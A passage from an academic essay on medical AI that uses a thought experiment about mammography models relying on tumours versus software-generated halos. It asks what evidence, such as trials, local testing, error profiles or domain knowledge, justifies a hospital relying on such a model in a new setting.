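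Doctors who received the same flags would have made the same decisions, so the trial would have had the same result with either model, and the benefit to patients would have been real. Tumours cause the halos at this hospital, so the artefact model's success there is not just luck. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a feature can predict an outcome without causing it, just as a symptom can support a diagnosis even though the disease causes the symptom.

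The models differ only at hospitals with other software. For simplicity, suppose that software never affects the tumour model:

| Software at the new hospital | Tumour model: sensitivity, specificity | Artefact model: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the trial | 90%, 95% | 90%, 95% |
| Leaves no halos | 90%, 95% | 0%, 100% |
| Also leaves halos around dense tissue | 90%, 95% | 90%, 60% |

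A buyer whose software leaves no halos might think it 80% likely that the product is the tumour model. The trial cannot change that figure, however many patients took part, because either model would have produced the same results. The buyer has to base the 80% on other evidence, such as knowledge of the images the developers used to train the model. The buyer's expected sensitivity is 0.8 × 90% = 72%, but the actual sensitivity at the hospital will be either 90% or zero.

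A local test on stored images changes this quickly. If the model flags a single known cancer, it cannot be the artefact model. If it misses the first cancer, the probability that it is the tumour model falls to

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.1}{0.8\times 0.1+0.2\times 1}=29\%,$$

and after a second miss in a row it falls to about 4%.

A buyer with the same software as the trial hospital cannot learn which of the two models it has, because both would find 90% of the cancers in any local test. The buyer may still have good reason to believe that its model finds 90% of cancers at the hospital today, but the local test gives no reason to believe that it will still do so after the next software upgrade.

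Real models have relied on features like the halo. The philosopher Alex John London (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, explains that the sickest patients in a hospital are the most likely to have X-rays taken with a portable machine or from a particular angle, so a model can improve its results by responding to those features instead of the disease. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, cite COVID-19 models for chest X-rays that probably relied on how hospitals had positioned their patients. These features are less stable than the halo because they depend on staff habits as well as equipment.

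### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. London argues that medicine is justified in using such treatments, and that hospitals should judge AI in the same way. As Ratti and Zuchowski reconstruct the argument, drug research and machine learning both rely on associations, often lack a theory to explain them, and have opaque inner workings. Medicine uses trials to manage the risks from these weaknesses, so trials should be able to manage them for AI too.

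Premise 1 requires only a reason to think that the cause is present, so lithium is not a counterexample. Doctors in one country prescribe it on the strength of trials in another without knowing what produced the effect. They still have reason to think the cause is present, because lithium is the same substance everywhere, human bodies are broadly alike, and the drug has a long record in many countries. A hospital whose scanner was not in the trial has no comparable reason, because it will give the model a kind of image that the trial did not include.

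Ratti and Zuchowski's own account of drug development supports this reply. They distinguish a treatment's reliability in its original setting from its reliability in a new one. Building on work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, they argue that drug research establishes not only that a drug works but also the right dose and timing, which patients benefit, and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful. A doctor then judges whether a new patient is within those limits. London's comparison therefore shows that a hospital can do without knowing the mechanism if it has this other information, which a trial of one AI product on one make of scanner mostly does not provide.

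*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that several authors have suggested that interpretable models, meaning ones people can understand, are likely to be less accurate, so prioritizing interpretability may be a "lethal prejudice". The paper replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable model to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to value interpretability. That is a good point about whether clinicians will use a model, but their preference is not evidence that the model will work on another scanner.

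### Features and flags

Premise 2 is true, but it may identify the wrong part of the process. A feature affects patients by changing the model's flags. If two women have the same kind of tumour and the same flag, they will normally get the same care, whether the model responded to the tumour or to a halo. A hospital could therefore describe the cause of the benefit as "correct flags on cancers that the radiologists would have missed". It can check for this by testing the model and comparing the flags with its radiologists' past decisions.

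Genin and Grote look for the mechanism in the clinic and suggest studying it with both statistics and sociological or ethnographic methods, such as observing how doctors work. They also want trials to show whether any improvement is stable over time, across patients and across clinicians with different experience. As doctors get used to a system, they may learn to ignore it or come to depend on it, and no one could predict which from a complete list of the model's input features.

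Features can also affect decisions directly, if the tool shows clinicians what it responded to. If the artefact were in a corner of the image and the program marked that corner, radiologists would probably dismiss many correct flags. Genin and Grote think it is better for clinicians to understand a system's reasoning, so that they can settle disagreements with it by ordinary clinical reasoning. They noted in 2021 that no trial had yet measured how much explanations help. A hospital that wants to rely on this benefit needs a trial in which clinicians saw the same explanations.

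### What a more varied trial reveals

How far premise 3 limits a hospital depends on the trial's design. If the trial covers ten hospitals with different software and only one program leaves halos, the artefact model will fail at nine of them. Success at all ten would show that a model does not depend on anything peculiar to one program, even if nobody could name the features it uses. Ratti and Zuchowski similarly argue that training on images from several hospitals and makes of equipment gives better reason to think that a model has learned stable patterns. Testing on more images from one source does not help in this way, because randomly splitting a dataset can leave the same artefact in both halves, as Mukundan and colleagues explain.

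Even a trial at varied sites leaves considerable doubt about whether a tool will work at the next hospital. If the tool works at all ten sites in a random sample of hospitals, the 95% confidence interval for the share of hospitals where it would fail runs from 0% to 31%. With 30 sites, the upper limit is 12%. Investigators must also publish each site's results. If a tool had 90% sensitivity at nine equally large sites but found no cancers at the tenth, its overall sensitivity would be 81%, which readers could mistake for moderately good performance at every site.

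A varied trial therefore weakens the argument without refuting it. Line 4 applies fully to a trial like MASAI, which used one make of machine, and less strongly to a trial that included many kinds of equipment and reported results for each.

### Trusting a reliable process

Premise 5 is the most doubtful step. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, deny that doctors need to see inside a model before they can trust its results. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four indicators support the claim that a process is reliable:

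- developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis suggests that the results are not an artefact of the model
- it has a history of successful use
- experts in the field have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that looking inside the model would help less than people expect. A program that displays another program's workings is usually opaque itself, so users have no more reason to believe the display than the original output. Grote, Genin and Sullivan share this concern in *Reliability in Machine Learning* (2024), noting that leading explanation tools can be wrong, contradict each other and be deliberately fooled.

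By Durán and Jongsma's own standard, however, an opaque explanation tool with a good record would be trustworthy. The record of heat maps so far is mixed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can help users better understand how a system behaves.

Reliabilism has a more serious difficulty with transport, because a process is reliable only over some range of cases. If the software at a third of all hospitals leaves halos only around tumours and the software at the rest leaves none, the artefact model's sensitivity is 90% at the first group, zero at the others and 30% on average. All three figures are correct, and a hospital needs to know which one applies to it. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines reliability as a propensity to give true results rather than a track record, and favours a version that refers to "an appropriate range of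 cases". The tumour model has that propensity over a wider range than the artefact model, but their records in the trial are the same.

Grote and colleagues describe Stefan Buijsman's proposal to measure reliability over a local range of circumstances, using a measure of similarity to decide what counts as local. Cartwright's objection to similarity applies here too, since someone must still say which similarities matter. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises the related problem that a comparison between a doctor's reliability and a model's can change with the level at which reliability is assessed.

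Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions. Their example is Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments and was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. They also end up calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they say that one of the commentators' most prominent worries was the use of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

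Grote and colleagues suspect that reliabilism may assume what it is meant to provide. Expert approval and a history of use are good indicators of reliability only where a profession already knows how to use such models well, and clinicians are still working that out. Reliabilism therefore gives grounds to reject premise 5 only if someone has measured the model's reliability on cases like the hospital's own.

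### An error profile in place of the features

A local test provides that measurement. In the thought experiment, a hospital without halos needed only a few known cancers to find out whether the product worked there. Grote and colleagues consider the possibility that a model's internal reliability is "just a red herring". On this view, transparency may not be necessary for justified trust if developers validate the model on data that represent its intended setting and suitable safeguards are in place. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe inspecting a model's reasons as a central and perhaps necessary way to assess it. To reconcile the two positions, they suggest that the need for transparency may depend on what the model is for.

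Knowing the model's input features can also be less useful than knowing its error profile. Even a buyer with the model's full formula could not predict its errors on a new scanner without knowing how that scanner changes the images.

Knowing that a model uses the "right" features also doesn't help much. Mia continued to rank cancers well in Grampian, so it was presumably responding to signs of cancer, but its recall rate still roughly tripled after the software upgrade. Knowing that Mia responded to tumours would not have warned the hospital of this increase.

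People may also disagree about which features a model should use. Grote and colleagues discuss a well-known example of a model that was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background. Such a model will obviously fail on a husky in the snow. In medicine, however, researchers often know too little about the causes to separate spurious signs from meaningful ones. Grote and colleagues conclude that, outside such obvious cases, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a feature makes a model more or less robust.

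The evidence so far favours testing the model over searching for its features, at least when a hospital has enough recent cases with known outcomes. This evidence is enough to reject premise 5 as a general claim.

### Cases that a local test cannot settle

A hospital may never see enough cases of a rare disease to measure a model's sensitivity to it. If an unusual type of tumour makes up 1 in 200 breast cancers, a service that finds 240 cancers a year will see about one such tumour annually. Even if the model flags the first five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to that type runs from 48% to 100%. Knowing which features the model uses could help here. If it relied on calcium deposits, for example, and this type of tumour rarely contained them, the hospital would have good reason to expect misses. If the tumours did contain calcium, that would be much weaker evidence that the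 model would detect them, because it might not respond to these particular deposits. Hospitals could also pool their cases, provided that differences in their equipment do not change how the model performs.

Delayed outcomes cause a different problem. A hospital that wants to test a model of five-year cancer risk on images from a new scanner must wait five years for complete results. If the hospital knew that the model relied on breast density, it could use the established link between density and later cancer and check immediately whether the new scanner shows density the same way. But knowing a model's features does not always remove the need to wait. Genin and Grote point out that current image-based systems cannot distinguish findings that will harm the patient from those that never will. Even someone who knew exactly how a model recognized tiny polyps would need long follow-up to find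 out whether removing them helps.

Unforeseen changes provide the best case for knowing the features. COVID-19 mutated quickly, and some of its early symptoms became less common. Suppose that a model flags everyone who has lost their sense of smell, and everyone with both a cough and a fever. At first, 60% of infected patients lose their sense of smell, and half of the others have a cough and a fever, so its sensitivity is

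$$60\%+40\%\times 0.5=80\%.$$

If a new variant causes loss of smell in only 15% of patients and nothing else changes, sensitivity falls to

$$15\%+85\%\times 0.5=57.5\%.$$

A hospital that knows the rule can work this out as soon as doctors notice the change in symptoms. Other hospitals have to wait for test results to show that the model is missing cases. Ratti and Zuchowski go further and say that people can anticipate such a shift only if they know the model uses those symptoms, or if they can connect its parts to what is known about the disease.

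This is right about anticipating the shift, but a hospital can sometimes protect its patients by detecting it early. Infections can be confirmed within days, so regular testing would soon reveal the problem. With a slow disease such as cancer, the model could miss cases for years before anyone noticed. Knowing the features is therefore most valuable where errors take a long time to discover. Even then, the hospital can use that knowledge to work out which changes would matter, but not whether one is coming.

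### Domain knowledge

Mukundan and colleagues take a position between London's and the strict requirement. They accept that a trial can provide strong evidence of benefit even if no one can fully explain how the model works. But they say the result supports a claim about only one intervention, outcome and setting. To extend it, a hospital has to explain how the new setting differs and which causal relationships stay the same. Neither the trial nor the mathematics of transport can supply this explanation, so they conclude that domain knowledge is "part of the justification for extending a trial result".

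They give the detection of diabetic eye disease as a good example. The disease causes visible signs in the retina, so there is a biological reason why a photograph should be enough to detect it. This makes a high accuracy figure more believable than it would be for a model said to detect dishonesty from a face. But the biology shows only that the photographs contain suitable features, not that the model uses them. In the thought experiment, the artefact model did not use the tumours, although they were visible too.

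Domain knowledge can be more useful when the features have names. Ratti and Zuchowski recount a 2020 study in which a model identified 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in genetic data, with 95% to 100% accuracy. Many of the microbes had no known connection with human disease, and some came from extreme environments where no human tissue would be found. In 2023, other researchers invalidated the result. Databases of microbes are widely contaminated with mislabelled human DNA, so the supposed microbial sequences could have been human. Testing the model on more samples processed with the same databases might have confirmed the original accuracy. Biologists could see that something was wrong because they knew what the features were and what kinds of microbe live in people.

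Another of their examples is a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care. Someone who knew about the intensive care, and knew that the model associated asthma with lower risk, could predict that it would dangerously underestimate their risk in a hospital that gave them ordinary care. London concludes instead that users need to know what the data record, which in this case was the risk of death given the treatment that patients normally received. A local test would also expose the problem, but only if someone thought to check errors separately for patients with asthma.

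These examples are less encouraging for imaging models. A biologist can say whether a microbe belongs in a tumour, and a doctor can say whether asthma is dangerous, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, even if a researcher isolates it.

### Knowing which differences matter

An intermediate position is that a hospital must know which differences between settings change the model's errors, such as a new detector or processing program. These differences are easier to discover than the model's input features, and the hospital need not know those features or what else happens inside the model.

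*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which London co-wrote, supports a position of this kind. McCradden and colleagues argue that a model, like a drug, helps patients only as part of an "intervention ensemble", meaning the model together with the knowledge and practices needed to use it well. The ensemble includes the conditions under which the tool meets its targets and outside which its performance should degrade. It also includes a plan for monitoring the tool when the clinic or the software changes. None of this requires a list of input features. They cite research in which clinicians often felt no need to understand how a model reached its predictions, but held inaccurate beliefs about what it could do.

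Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar record for machine learning. It would cover what hardware and software the system needs, where its data came from, and whether the images were unprocessed or processed with a particular manufacturer's software. A hospital could then compare these conditions with its own.

In the thought experiment, this would mean knowing that the product works with some processing programs and fails with others. The hospital would not need to have heard of halos. The table compares what different buyers could predict if their product were the artefact model:

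| What the buyer knows | The hospital today | After a change to software that others have tested | After a change to entirely new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The local error profile | Yes | No | No |
| The local error profile, and which tested programs change the errors | Yes | Yes | No, but knows to test before relying on it |
| That the model responds to halos | Roughly, after checking its images for halos | Roughly, after checking for halos | Roughly, after checking for halos |

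The first row shows that the intermediate position is too strict if it covers every use of a model. A hospital with a good local test can justifiably rely on the model's current error rates without knowing what would change them. It needs to know which differences matter to rely on someone else's test or to judge when its own is out of date.

The last column shows the drawbacks of this position. A list of differences that have mattered so far is never complete, and no previous test covers entirely new software. Someone who knew about the halos could look at a few sample images and make a prediction. A hospital usually learns about an upgrade beforehand and can test the model again, so it loses little by not knowing the features. It loses more when a supplier changes the software without telling anyone, or when the disease itself changes. It then needs continuous monitoring, which detects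 some errors only after they have harmed patients.

Whether this counts as mechanistic knowledge depends on which mechanism one means. The Grampian researchers knew that the upgrade caused the extra flags, which is causal knowledge about one stage of the process that leads from a patient to an outcome. Steel's method of comparing mechanisms needs this kind of knowledge, but not an account of every part within a stage.

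Genin and Grote reach a compatible view from Russo and Williamson's 2007 thesis that statistical evidence for a causal claim in the health sciences always needs the support of a plausible mechanism. Genin and Grote locate that mechanism in the clinic. On their account, a hospital that knows how its scanner affects the flags and how its staff act on them has mechanistic knowledge of the intervention, even though it doesn't know the model's internal workings. For most hospitals, this knowledge is enough to satisfy premise 1, although they can't use it to anticipate the effects of a change that nobody has thought to test.
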